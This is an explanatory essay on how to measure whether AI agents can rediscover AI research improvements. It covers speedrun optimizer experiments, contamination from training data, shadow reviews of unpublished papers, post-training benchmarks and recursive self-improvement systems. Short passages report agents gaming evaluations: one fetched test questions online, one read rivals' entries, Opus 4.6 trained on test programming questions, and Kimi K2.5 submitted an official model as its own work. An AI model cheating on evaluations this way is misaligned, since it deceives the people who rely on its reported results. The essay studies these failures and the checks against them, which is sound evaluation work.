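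This is an improvement over the agents in the May experiment, which kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. When Prime Intellect had Opus 4.7 prune its recipe thoroughly and retune some settings, the result improved by about 20 steps.

Some agents also checked their reasoning on small simulations before starting a training run. Kimi K3 investigated Muon's central calculation, which is meant to give an update equal strength in all directions. The strengths should all have been 1, but they ranged from 0.68 to 1.13. Kimi K3 found new coefficients that brought them within 0.1% of 1 in a precise simulation, but when it trained a model with them, the loss was slightly worse. It revised its hypothesis in response, so it was doing more than trying random settings.

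Prime Intellect judged that no run produced a fundamentally new method. The techniques that worked all resembled published ones, which may have appeared in the models' training data. The experiment most clearly shows the models' skill in choosing, testing and combining ideas.

### How much 81.7% amounts to

Fable 5's score is the best of several runs. Prime Intellect reports that two runs of the same model and setup typically ended up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, or 8% of the gap. If the results are normally distributed, the best of three runs would beat an average run by about 40 steps, or 6% of the gap. This estimate is rough because the spread may grow or shrink over a week, but selecting the best run could hardly account for most of Fable 5's score. Variation between runs could easily account for smaller differences, such as Opus 5's 10-step lead over Kimi K3, so one run of each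 model can't establish which is better.

The denominator is less certain. Prime Intellect's stricter rule raised the baseline from the contest's 3,250 steps to 3,290. If the 2,600-step submission also needed 40 more steps to pass, Fable 5's share would rise to 87%, and it would rise further if the contest rejected the submission.

Changing the date of the human record used for comparison makes a much bigger difference. In mid-May, the record stood at 2,990. Against that record, Fable 5 would have closed 188% of the gap and Opus 5 123%. Both models got further offline, within nine days, than the human contestants had by then, although the contestants work in their spare time and with much less hardware. By August, the human record had improved enough that the same results closed only part of the gap.

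The name "human record" is also doubtful now, because Opus 4.7 had held the record at 2,930 steps in May and later contestants could build on its published recipe. If they did, an AI had already made some of the progress that Fable 5 recovered.

People also made the search easier by setting the problem. Unlike a researcher at the frontier, the agents knew that a better method existed, which gave them a reason to continue after dozens of failures. The track's rules directed them to the optimizer and its settings, where people had already shown that large savings were possible. The checking program determined what counted as success. Within those limits, the agents proposed the changes, chose among them and ran the experiments without help.

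Fable 5 made a modest gain, reducing the number of steps by a factor of 1.21. If this carried over in full to frontier models, it would equal about one month of progress at Ho's central estimate of a 10-fold improvement in software efficiency each year. That assumption is generous. A more elaborate optimizer does more arithmetic at each step, so fewer steps may not mean proportionally less computation, and Prime Intellect does not claim that methods from this kind of speedrun will work at larger scale. The test also covers only one kind of improvement and excludes changes to the architecture, the data or post-training.

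Results also depend on the computing budget. Fable 5's run used eight processors for 8.7 days, about 1,670 processor-hours. OpenAI also evaluates its models on the speedrun, but according to Prime Intellect it gives the agent one H100 processor for less than a day, on the track that measures training time. Half of Fable 5's result came after the first day, even with eight processors, so a short test on one processor could miss much of what a model can do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Prime Intellect's published comparison includes those models but predates GPT-6 Astra.

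### Starting near the current record

METR (2026) ran a much harder test, starting six agents from a recent human record. This was the 78th record on the main track, set in March 2026, which trains the model in 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and use 32 H100 processors. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. METR questioned the models and found no knowledge of later records, so these improvements are probably genuine discoveries.

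Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also seemed to make progress. Their gains disappeared when METR reran the final scripts, because the agents had kept versions that got fast times by chance. Prime Intellect's eight-run rule is meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

Opus 4.8 took part in both experiments. Starting from the optimizer track's baseline, it cut the number of steps by 8%, but starting from a record that people had refined for almost two years, it cut the time by only 1.5%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the tracks measure different things and the agents worked with different tools. But the contrast may arise because an old baseline leaves many improvements to find, including easy ones, most of which a current record already contains. A high gap share from an old baseline is therefore weak evidence that an AI could make the next improvement. Prime Intellect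 cites a similar result from NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the company Intology, in which agents without internet access had about 2.7 days on eight H100s and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

METR also compared the agents' costs with people's. It estimated that people need about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, based on interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by a language model. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same gain. The agent is better value only below that budget, which METR estimated at $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

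Those figures depend heavily on what human work costs. If people could achieve a 1% improvement for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would drop to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The interviews probably understate the human effort, since they leave out work by the researchers whose papers the contestants used. METR thinks its agents wasted money on inefficient experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. But it doubts that cheaper experiments would have made the final improvements much larger.

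METR asked the contest's maintainer which changes he would accept. He estimated that about 70% of the two leading agents' ideas were usable, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. His favourite was GPT-5.5's overhaul of how the program loads its training text, which the agent had found by studying where the program spent its time. He described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs", less likely to help with other models. He would have rejected a change by Opus 4.8 that continued training past the planned end of its schedule and stopped at the first check where the loss reached the target. The change saved about 0.55%, but he considered it too brittle because it was tuned so closely to the contest's exact target.

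## Whether a rediscovery is independent of the training data

All of the speedrun's records are public, so an agent that matches one may have recalled it from its training data. METR notes that the record descriptions often cite the paper or tweet behind the idea. A model trained on internet text could therefore have seen several descriptions of the same improvement.

The AI system could also have read about a closely related improvement in the research literature. METR considers this indirect contamination harder to rule out than direct copying. The prompt itself may contain a hint, such as a description of the change or an instruction to look at one component.

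Merely knowing that a better method exists makes the search easier. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that one exists and that, if it does, each attempt has a 2% chance of finding it. After 50 failures, the agent should lower its estimate that the method exists to 27% and might sensibly stop. An agent that already knows the method exists doesn't have this reason to give up.

### Cutting off the internet

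Agents with internet access sometimes download the answers. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to tune small language models. Some fetched the test questions from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, and trained their models on them. Cutting off internet access prevents this and also stops agents from reading other contestants' entries, as Opus 4.7 did in Prime Intellect's first speedrun experiment.

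The model still has everything it learned in training, and the traces Prime Intellect published from its offline runs suggest that this is a lot. Kimi K3 wrote out SOAP, a published optimizer, and DeepSeek V4 Pro tried variants of another, PSGD. Opus 5 compared the baseline's version of Muon with one that used the coefficients in Muon's published code (3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315). Unless those values were also in the agent's files, Opus 5 reproduced them exactly from its training.

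Remembering a method didn't guarantee a working version of it. Kimi K3's first SOAP run ended with a loss of 4.79, against about 3.31 for Muon. It reproduced the fault on a small artificial problem, found that the updates were almost at right angles to the intended direction, and fixed the code. The loss fell to 3.57, which was still too high, and Kimi K3 dropped SOAP.

Prime Intellect also gave a few runs a tool for searching papers, but found the models slightly more creative without it. The models' training data ends at different dates, so the ranking may partly reflect which papers each model was trained on. For instance, training data from after mid-May 2026 could include Opus 4.7's 2,930-step recipe.

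### Using improvements newer than the model

An improvement that people made after a model's cutoff can't be in its training data. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) therefore started an AI search from the newest speedrun record of August 2025. The search program repeatedly prompted o3, which OpenAI had released that April, to improve a training script from a growing collection, with other scripts included for inspiration. After about 900 scripts, the fastest valid one took 172.68 seconds, against 175.2 for the existing record.

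o3 could not have copied a faster record that did not yet exist. But its main change was to store the large matrices that Muon updates in a less precise number format, which is a standard way to save time. The general idea was almost certainly in the training data, and o3 found a new place to apply it. The gain of 1.4% is also small enough to be doubtful. Choosing the fastest of 900 scripts favours lucky runs, the mistake that two older models made in METR's later experiment.

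Some findings could not have come from the literature. Station, a research system from the company Dualverse AI, discovered that the speedrun's compiled code was ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. However, a person shares the credit for the resulting record, and METR doesn't know how closely people directed the system or how many attempts failed first.

The date an idea became public is easiest to establish when the idea has appeared in only one place. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that many of the improvements that cut the record from 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds in 2025 had not yet appeared outside the contest's code repository. If a model's training text ends before July 2025, an evaluator can be fairly sure that the model was not trained on these improvements in that form. But they will soon stop being useful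 for testing independence, because the next model will probably have been trained on them.

### Graded hints, memory checks and older text

Graded hints let an evaluator measure how much information an agent needs before it succeeds. If a model already remembers a change, a description of it should add little. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, o3-mini's score with pseudocode was more than twice what any agent averaged without a hint. This suggests that memory contributed little to the agents' scores, but it doesn't prove it, because pseudocode can also help a model use something it only partly remembers.

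Even the vaguest hint in that experiment described the actual change. A fuller series would start with no information, then reveal that a better method exists, then identify which component to look at, and then describe the change. Prime Intellect told all its agents that a better method existed, so its experiment can't show how much that knowledge helped.

A memory check tests whether the model can reproduce the text of the improvement. An evaluator might show the model the first half of a record's script and see whether it completes the rest word for word, or compare the probability it assigns to the original description with the probability it assigns to a fresh paraphrase. Reproducing the text is strong evidence of memory, since a model is very unlikely to arrive at three five-digit coefficients by chance, but failing to reproduce it is much weaker evidence of independence, because a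 model can retain an idea without its wording. METR used a looser form of this check when it asked its speedrun agents about later records.

The most thorough safeguard is to train a model only on text from before the improvement. To test whether an AI could have invented the Transformer, a developer would have to cut off the training text in early 2017. The developer would also have to leave out synthetic text, because the models that generated it may have been trained on text about later ideas. Papers that led up to the Transformer would remain, but its human inventors had those as well.

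Today's agents learned to write code and run experiments partly from recent material. A model trained without that material might fail even when it has a good idea, because it programs too poorly to test it. Zhao and colleagues' agents often had this problem.

### Questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of published answers by taking one central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An AI agent worked on each question, and one of the original paper's authors then reviewed the result as if for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

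One paper, on "personas", was by a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. The team studied whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled as directions in its parameter space. The other paper, with a lead author at the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions about tables of data after reading some labelled examples. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, without knowing the right answers for that data.

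Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model usage, rented graphics processors and open access to the web. It ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program, and could delegate work to subagents. One subagent acted as a referee and saw only the finished paper and a review form. The agent could also send drafts to three external AI reviewing tools. People intervened to fix a software bug, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

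The original authors phrased the questions without suggesting an approach, but the TabPFN question listed properties that set these models apart and required the solution to depend on those properties. The agent therefore knew where the authors expected to find an answer.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing directory. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The reviews were much less favourable:

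| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

### Why the reviewers rejected both papers

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected most to its central claim. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The paper also proposed an alarm that used only the model's outputs. The alarm beat two existing methods on artificial data, but its score fell from 0.76 there to 0.60 on real data (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Nguyen also judged that the alarm copied or partly copied other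 researchers' published methods. Keeping the original paper secret had not stopped the agent from relying on the rest of the literature.

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found its experimental choices bizarre. The agent picked five traits by hand, such as "cheerful" and "verbose", trained models on text typical of each trait, and measured success mainly by counting words typical of that trait, which is close to circular. The paper also reported that its method worked no better than an existing one of equal capacity. The one result Africa found significant was that a model could pick up the style of misaligned answers without giving seriously misaligned advice.

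Both reviewers said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. In a limited sense, the agents rediscovered something independently, although the same published literature may have led both them and the authors to similar ideas. The agents did poorly at deciding what to do when an idea wasn't working. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches, rejected all of them within fourteen hours, and never tried a fundamentally different one.

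Both agents could have continued, as they had more than half of their model budget left. The referee subagent never recommended acceptance, and its criticisms overlapped with those of the human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to poor judgement and a lack of creative problem-solving, though some co-authors see it as a failure of reasoning.

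To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent did better in that it found a real dataset. But it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. Like the earlier agent, it ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution.

### How far two cases go

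Two rejections are weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still have a 25% chance of failing twice in a row. The collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance of acceptance. If that was right for each paper, the chance of two rejections was 49% (0.7 × 0.7). The logs are more informative than the number of rejections, because much the same mistakes recurred with a second model and a different agent program.

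The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in his own way. Members of the core team acknowledge that they are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. They published the reviews so that others could judge them. The reviewers' criticisms overlap with the AI referee's, which makes it less likely that bias alone explains the rejections.

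The original authors had worked for months and used far more computing power, so the experiment doesn't show what a person could have done in six days. It also didn't include Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, which Kirgis and colleagues could not test properly because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

For progress between model generations, the choice of questions matters more. Neither paper was about training a better model with less computation. An optimizer experiment gives a clear score within minutes, while a question about personas requires the researcher to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development depends on such open-ended work. If most frontier development is improving a known score, their result is compatible with AI finding a large part of the gain.

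### Whether recombining known ideas is discovery

The agents did much better in the speedrun, where the goal was clear, but they still did not come up with a fundamentally new method. The lack of novelty surprised Prime Intellect, which could not tell whether the cause was the speedrun itself or a limit of the models.

One can argue that such agents discover nothing. If every idea they use comes from a published paper, people did the inventing and the agents only selected and adjusted. An AI with this limit would depend on people for new ideas. Once it had tried the useful combinations, progress would slow to the rate at which people had new ideas. It might also miss the most valuable ideas, such as the Transformer, which accounts for most of the estimated gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023.

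But this standard would also disqualify much of human researchers' work. METR graded each speedrun record by how obvious its idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as moving to a new software library or adapting a known technique, made training about 21 times faster, out of a total speedup of 31 times. The switch to FlexAttention alone gave a 30% speedup. On a logarithmic scale, shallow and moderate ideas account for 89% of the gain, and deeper ideas, including Muon, account for the other 11%.

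Recombination is also hard to distinguish from invention. Bigram Hash Embedding gives the model extra information about pairs of neighbouring pieces of text. METR classes it as an invention, but it combines an idea from 2017 with ideas from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Even the Transformer's central mechanism, attention, came from earlier translation models.

By April 2026, four speedrun records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. But only a third of all records since January 2025 were inventions, so four records picked at random would include no inventions about 20% of the time. METR therefore does not treat the four as good evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people.

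An estimate of how much of the next generation's gain AI could find should therefore include recombination. Excluding it would hold AI to a standard that most human improvements do not meet. The objection is stronger against forecasts in which AI keeps improving itself without people, because that progress would eventually need new ideas to combine.

### The laboratories' own improvements

AI companies have the best test material. A developer knows which changes separate its new model from the last one, can measure what they save at full scale, and has often published none of them. OpenAI, for example, could give GPT-6 Astra its own training recipe and see how many of the changes in GPT-6.2 Astra it finds. Unlike the speedrun, this test would include improvements that only help large models.

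An agent could have access to an idea even if the developer had kept it secret. The developer would have to check that the model's training data contained neither the company's later code nor conversations in which staff worked out the ideas, and cut the agent off from the internal network as well as the internet. A competitor might also have published the same idea under another name.

The publicly known laboratory tests are less direct. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, lists research tasks such as writing processor code, forecasting time series and training a language model. OpenAI uses the speedrun. Anthropic came closer to a direct test when it asked Claude models for the next step in real research sessions, because those sessions were its own unpublished work, but this covered only single decisions. It is not publicly clear whether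 any laboratory has held back one of its own improvements and asked an AI to find it.

Outsiders could rarely check such a test. They would need to know what the improvement was to confirm that the AI had found it, and to search the training data to confirm that the AI had not read about it, but developers guard both kinds of information. Anthropic had a similar problem in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. In passages quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research, based on interviews with the people involved. It calls the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive.

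An independent evaluator with inside access could examine both the improvement and the training data, but might be unable to publish what it saw, as happened with much of METR's evidence from Anthropic. A laboratory could at least publish a cryptographic hash of the improvement's description before the test, then release the description once it no longer had commercial value. This would prove that the laboratory had not changed the target afterwards, but not that the model had never seen the idea.

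## Improvements found in post-training and in laboratories' own systems

Outsiders can test an AI on post-training without knowing any developer's secret methods, because companies such as Google and Alibaba publish two versions of many of their smaller models, a raw model straight from pretraining and a finished model that their own staff post-trained. The benchmark scores of these two versions are the ends of the gap used to calculate a gap share. B is the raw model's score, H is the finished model's score, and A is the score after an AI has post-trained the raw model. Since higher scores are better here, the formula becomes (A − B) / (H − B).

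### A ten-hour test

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) turned this comparison into a test for agents. Each agent receives a raw model, a target benchmark, one H100 processor and ten hours. It can use the internet but gets no starter code, training data or suggested method. The four raw models have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The seven benchmarks cover school mathematics, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming, function calling (writing exact commands for other software), creative writing and health advice. A full evaluation therefore takes 28 runs, and the agent can build a different specialist model in each.

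The agent may not train on the test questions, alter the scoring program or submit a different model. A language model checks the agent's code and data afterwards, and any run it flags gets the raw model's score.

The overall score is a weighted average, in which each benchmark's weight is proportional to 1 / (H − B). Multiplying a benchmark's improvement by that weight gives its gap share, up to a constant. The gap share of the overall score is therefore the plain average of the seven separate gap shares. In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2, compared with 7.5 for the raw models and 51.1 for the official versions:

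(23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) = 15.7 / 43.6 = 36%

Rank and colleagues got two-thirds of the way to that score without training anything. They raised the average to 18.1 by showing the raw models a few worked examples before each question. Raw models often score below their ability because they put answers in the wrong format. One scored 8.5% on a multiple-choice science test where guessing would give 25%. If the starting point is 18.1 instead of 7.5, Opus 4.6 closed only 15% of the remaining gap. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent could reach about 30 just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers.

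The agent is at a disadvantage against official versions because it has only ten processor-hours for post-training, while developers spend thousands. But it also has an easier task, since it only has to raise one score and developers need a model that can do many things. In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's own version. This is a real improvement on one task, but it doesn't show that the agent could have produced Google's general-purpose assistant.

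Some agents also cheated. The checking model flagged Opus 4.6 in 12 of 84 runs, mostly for training on programming questions from the test. Kimi K2.5 handed in an official finished model after its own attempts at training had failed. If the check misses such a case, the agent gets credit in the gap share for progress it copied from the answers or from the developer.

### What raised the scores

The best score rose quickly. The version of *PostTrainBench* for the 2026 ICML conference gives 27.9, a gap share of 47%. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper from November, lists 36.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol working in Codex, a gap share of 66%. The average conceals large differences between benchmarks:

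| Benchmark | Raw models | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Official versions | Gap share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 94.4 | 85.0 | 111% |
| Programming | 12.8 | 64.0 | 71.5 | 87% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 30.1 | 36.2 | 78% |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 69.5 | 87.0 | 74% |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 27.4 | 43.3 | 53% |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 26.4 | 70.2 | 36% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 7.5 | 29.2 | 21% |

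Sol did best where a correct answer mostly requires an exact format, and worst in competition mathematics and creative writing. The formula has no upper limit, so the surplus in function calling makes up for part of the shortfall elsewhere. OpenAI uses a shorter variant, PostTrainBench-Lite, that caps each gap share at 100%.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. GPT-5.4 in Codex scored 20.2 in the original experiment, 19.0 in the table in *TrainExplorer*, and 23.2 in a third test that used an H20, a processor with much less computing power than an H100. The benchmark's maintainers also tightened the rules against cheating in July 2026. Differences of a few points between papers are therefore weak evidence of which agent is better, and the most informative comparisons change one thing within a single experiment.

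Yu, Yin and colleagues made such a comparison in *AutoTrainess* (June 2026). They gave agents written workflows for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping a log. The workflows describe the habits of experienced engineers: reading the scoring program before formatting the training data, trying a small run before a large one, and writing down what failed. With the workflows, GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.2 to 26.9 on the same type of processor. Two other combinations of model and agent program gained 3.6 and 7.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

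*TrainExplorer* describes a system in which a planning agent first picks candidate methods from a library of more than 300 research papers. Other agents then change one component at a time, so they can tell which change helped. With GLM-5.2, this raised the score from 31.7 to 39.0. The agents also changed their training strategy in 37.5% of cases, compared with 9.5% for the same model in Claude Code.

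The gap shares below are calculated from the published scores. Each row compares one model with and without an addition, and the set-up varies between rows.

| Model | Without | With | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36% | 45% | Workflows based on human experience |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11% | 28% | The same workflows |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 72% | Library of papers, one change at a time |

The underlying model didn't change in any of these rows, so people can take credit for designing whatever produced the gain. An evaluator who reported only that "an AI closed 45% of the gap" would be crediting the AI with human expertise that it received in writing.

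It is harder to say which part of that expertise mattered. Yu and colleagues removed the AutoTrainess workflows one at a time while the agent trained Qwen3-4B. The agent scored 32.6 with all the workflows and 26.7 with none, a gain of 5.9 points. Removing the training workflow lowered the score by 12.4 points, the evaluation workflow by 8.6, logging and planning by 8.5, and data preparation by 3.5. These losses add up to 33 points, more than five times the gain from the whole set. Without the training workflow, the agent did worse than with no workflows at all, perhaps because the others were written to work with it. Crediting each workflow with the points lost when it was removed would badly overstate its contribution.

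### One model for six kinds of task

A developer has to release one model that does many things, but PostTrainBench doesn't require this. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a task closer to the developer's. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight processors, worked for 104 hours on the raw model Qwen3-4B-Base. They had to produce a single model that was good at mathematics, logic, programming, general knowledge, following instructions and carrying out multi-step household tasks in a text simulation.

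The agents could train on public data and on output from their own models, but could not call or download any other model. People gave them no research advice. The agents could check their progress on a development suite, which had one benchmark for each ability. Zhou and colleagues also kept a hidden suite that tested the same abilities with different questions, and the agents didn't know it existed.

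| Model | Development suite | Hidden suite |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, the starting point | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an official version | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, an official reasoning version | 80.5 | 63.0 |

On the hidden suite, the agents closed 101% of the gap to the Instruct version, and the difference between their model and that version is well within the margin of error. With the shorter limits on answer length used during the search, they closed 97%. They closed only 72% of the gap to the reasoning version, which may be the fairer target because the agents' model also reasons at length before answering.

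The match with the Instruct version also depends on the household tasks. The agents trained their model on expert demonstrations of such tasks, and it beat the Instruct version by a wide margin there. Without that benchmark, their model trails by about four points on both suites under the shorter limits. It is much weaker at logic puzzles, scoring 62.5 on the hidden ones against the Instruct version's 77.7.

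Athanor's result isn't comparable with the PostTrainBench scores. The agents' jobs used 3,086 processor-hours, about 300 times the allowance for one PostTrainBench run. The agents also had starter code and a team of four, and the benchmarks were different. The experiment can't show how much of the better result came from Opus 5.5 being a stronger model.

### How the agents reached that level

The agents used four known methods in sequence. In the line of models that led to the final one, fine-tuning the raw model on written solutions brought the score on the development suite to 49.7. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 61.7, averaging the parameters of several agents' models raised it to 65.5, and training on the models' own best answers raised it to 66.1.

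The most inventive step was one agent's fix for a model that kept repeating itself. The evaluator mostly used greedy decoding, in which a model always writes the most probable next piece of text. The agent inspected its model's unfinished answers and found that many were stuck repeating the same words. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because it trains on randomly sampled answers, which rarely get stuck.

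The agent therefore produced a quarter of the training answers greedily, so that the model lost reward whenever it fell into a loop. On a small set of test questions, loops fell from 86 to 18, and within hours the other three agents had copied the change. This is a better example of AI research than the final score, because the agent found out why its model was failing and designed a fix, and no person suggested either.

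People and other AI systems had already supplied a lot, though. The starter code, run unchanged, closed 30% of the gap on the hidden suite. Within the first hour, every agent chose the same public collection of reasoning examples, which made up 76–87% of the public data in each agent's first training mixture. Its publishers had generated it with a stronger model, so the agents learned indirectly from a stronger model even though they weren't allowed to consult one.

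The experiment's operator also affected how the agents worked together. For almost 16 hours, the agents sent each other no notes and shared no models. The operator then told them that the result would count for the whole team, which their instructions had not said, and 56 seconds later one agent fetched a teammate's model. After hour 21, every new best model combined training by several agents. The operator's message contained no research advice, but the agents might not have combined their work without it.

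The search cost about $11,800, of which $1,074 paid for the agents' own computation. It reached a score of about 60 after $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000. Zhou and colleagues think progress slowed because four copies of one model had much the same ideas. The agents opened 43 of the 447 available datasets and never ran a controlled comparison of two data sources. They noticed badly formatted or overlong examples but seldom checked whether the answers they trained on were correct.

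This was one experiment, and the same team built the environment and the scoring program and ran the evaluations. The hidden suite guards against tuning to the visible questions, but it doesn't replace independent replication.

### Improving the agent instead of the model

An agent can also improve its own program, the code around the language model that controls what input the model receives, which attempts it continues and when it stops. Rewriting that code can make the agent more effective without changing the model.

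*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI in which one agent proposes a change to a second agent's code. The changed agent then works on tasks in machine learning, optimisation puzzles and agent design, with a fixed budget for each. AIDE² keeps the change only if the average grade goes up.

The agent doing the tasks never sees the data used for that grade, so it can't raise the grade just by fitting the scores it can see. The fixed budget also prevents it from getting a better result by using more computation.

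In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. They included a new way of choosing which attempt to continue and better management of the agent's memory. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own agent, the product of two years of human work, scored 0.749, so the gap share was

(0.778 − 0.703) / (0.749 − 0.703) = 163%

This doesn't mean that AIDE² repeated two years of work in eight days. It started from a simplified version of an existing Weco agent, so people had already designed the basic search method. Weco's human-built agent also proposed all the rewrites. Picking the best of many graded candidates also favours those that scored well by luck, even when the grading data is hidden.

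Tests on four outside benchmarks are more convincing, because none of them had influenced the selection. The final agent matched or beat Weco's agent on all four, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the original tasks. In two further runs of AIDE², one accepted two rewrites and the other accepted four. However, Weco was evaluating its own system, and it chose the tasks and ran the comparisons itself.

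The language models stayed the same throughout, with Claude Opus 4.7 proposing the rewrites and Gemini 3 Flash doing the tasks. AIDE² therefore found none of the improvements that separate one model generation from the next. It could contribute to them indirectly if a better research agent goes on to find better training methods. For the loop to speed itself up, an improved agent would also have to be better at proposing rewrites. When Srikanth and colleagues had an improved agent propose them, they couldn't tell whether it did so any better than the human-built agent.

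Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026, *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*) changed the language model inside the agent. They collected 324 sessions in which stronger AI systems had successfully post-trained small models, and trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to imitate them. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, which raised its gap share from 13% to 51%. This improved the model itself, but only at one kind of work, and people designed the training programme. Gao and colleagues note that they haven't had the trained model build its own successor.

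### Large local gains in production

Changes to a company's working systems avoid many of these problems, because the company can measure the result in actual use. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which Gemini models repeatedly rewrite a program and an automatic scorer selects the best versions. One rewrite made a kernel, a low-level routine used in training Gemini, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

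The two numbers differ so much because the kernel accounts for only a small part of training. If it takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes 1.23 times as fast, the saving is

f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.187f

A saving of 1% implies that f, the kernel's share of training time, is about 5.3%, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that much. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that haven't become faster limit the gain for the whole.

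A 1% saving is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 1.01. That is about a day and a half of progress at Ho's central estimate of a 10-fold gain in software efficiency each year. It can still save a lot of money on a large training run, and a company could find many such gains. But adding up the percentage gains in individual parts of the system would greatly exaggerate their total effect.

Google's engineers chose the kernel and set up the scoring, but AlphaEvolve deserves credit for the new code because it found a faster version than the one they had written. The measurement in the announcement is Google's own, and outsiders can't repeat it without access to Gemini's training system.

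OpenAI has reportedly made a larger claim, that GPT-5.6 Sol's work raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. Token generation is the step in which a finished model writes its output. No outside confirmation of the figure is known, and it isn't clear who chose the target or how OpenAI measured the gain.

If the claim is right, a model would need about 13% less computation to write the same amount of text. That would make it cheaper to run, but not more capable. It could also speed up reinforcement learning, where models write large numbers of practice answers. If writing those answers took half of a run's computation, the whole run would need about 6.5% less.

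OpenAI has also described how Sol post-trained Luna, the smallest model in the same family. According to The Decoder, a researcher gave Sol a loosely worded prompt to find the right training configurations, choose suitable processors, launch the training script and check that it was running properly. OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

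The instructions suggest that the training script already existed and that Sol's job was to set it up and run it. That would be substantial engineering on a real product, but not evidence that Sol devised the improvements in Luna. Sol also scored 16 points higher than GPT-5.5 on a set of research tasks that OpenAI itself built and scored.

### From 3-fold to 52-fold on a fixed task

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The faster code must pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3-fold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

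With that 4-fold speedup as H, Mythos Preview's gap share is 131% on the plain formula and 285% on the logarithmic one. These percentages don't mean it is better than the best human programmers, because H is the speedup one person can achieve in a working day. Nobody has published how much faster a team could make the same code in a month.

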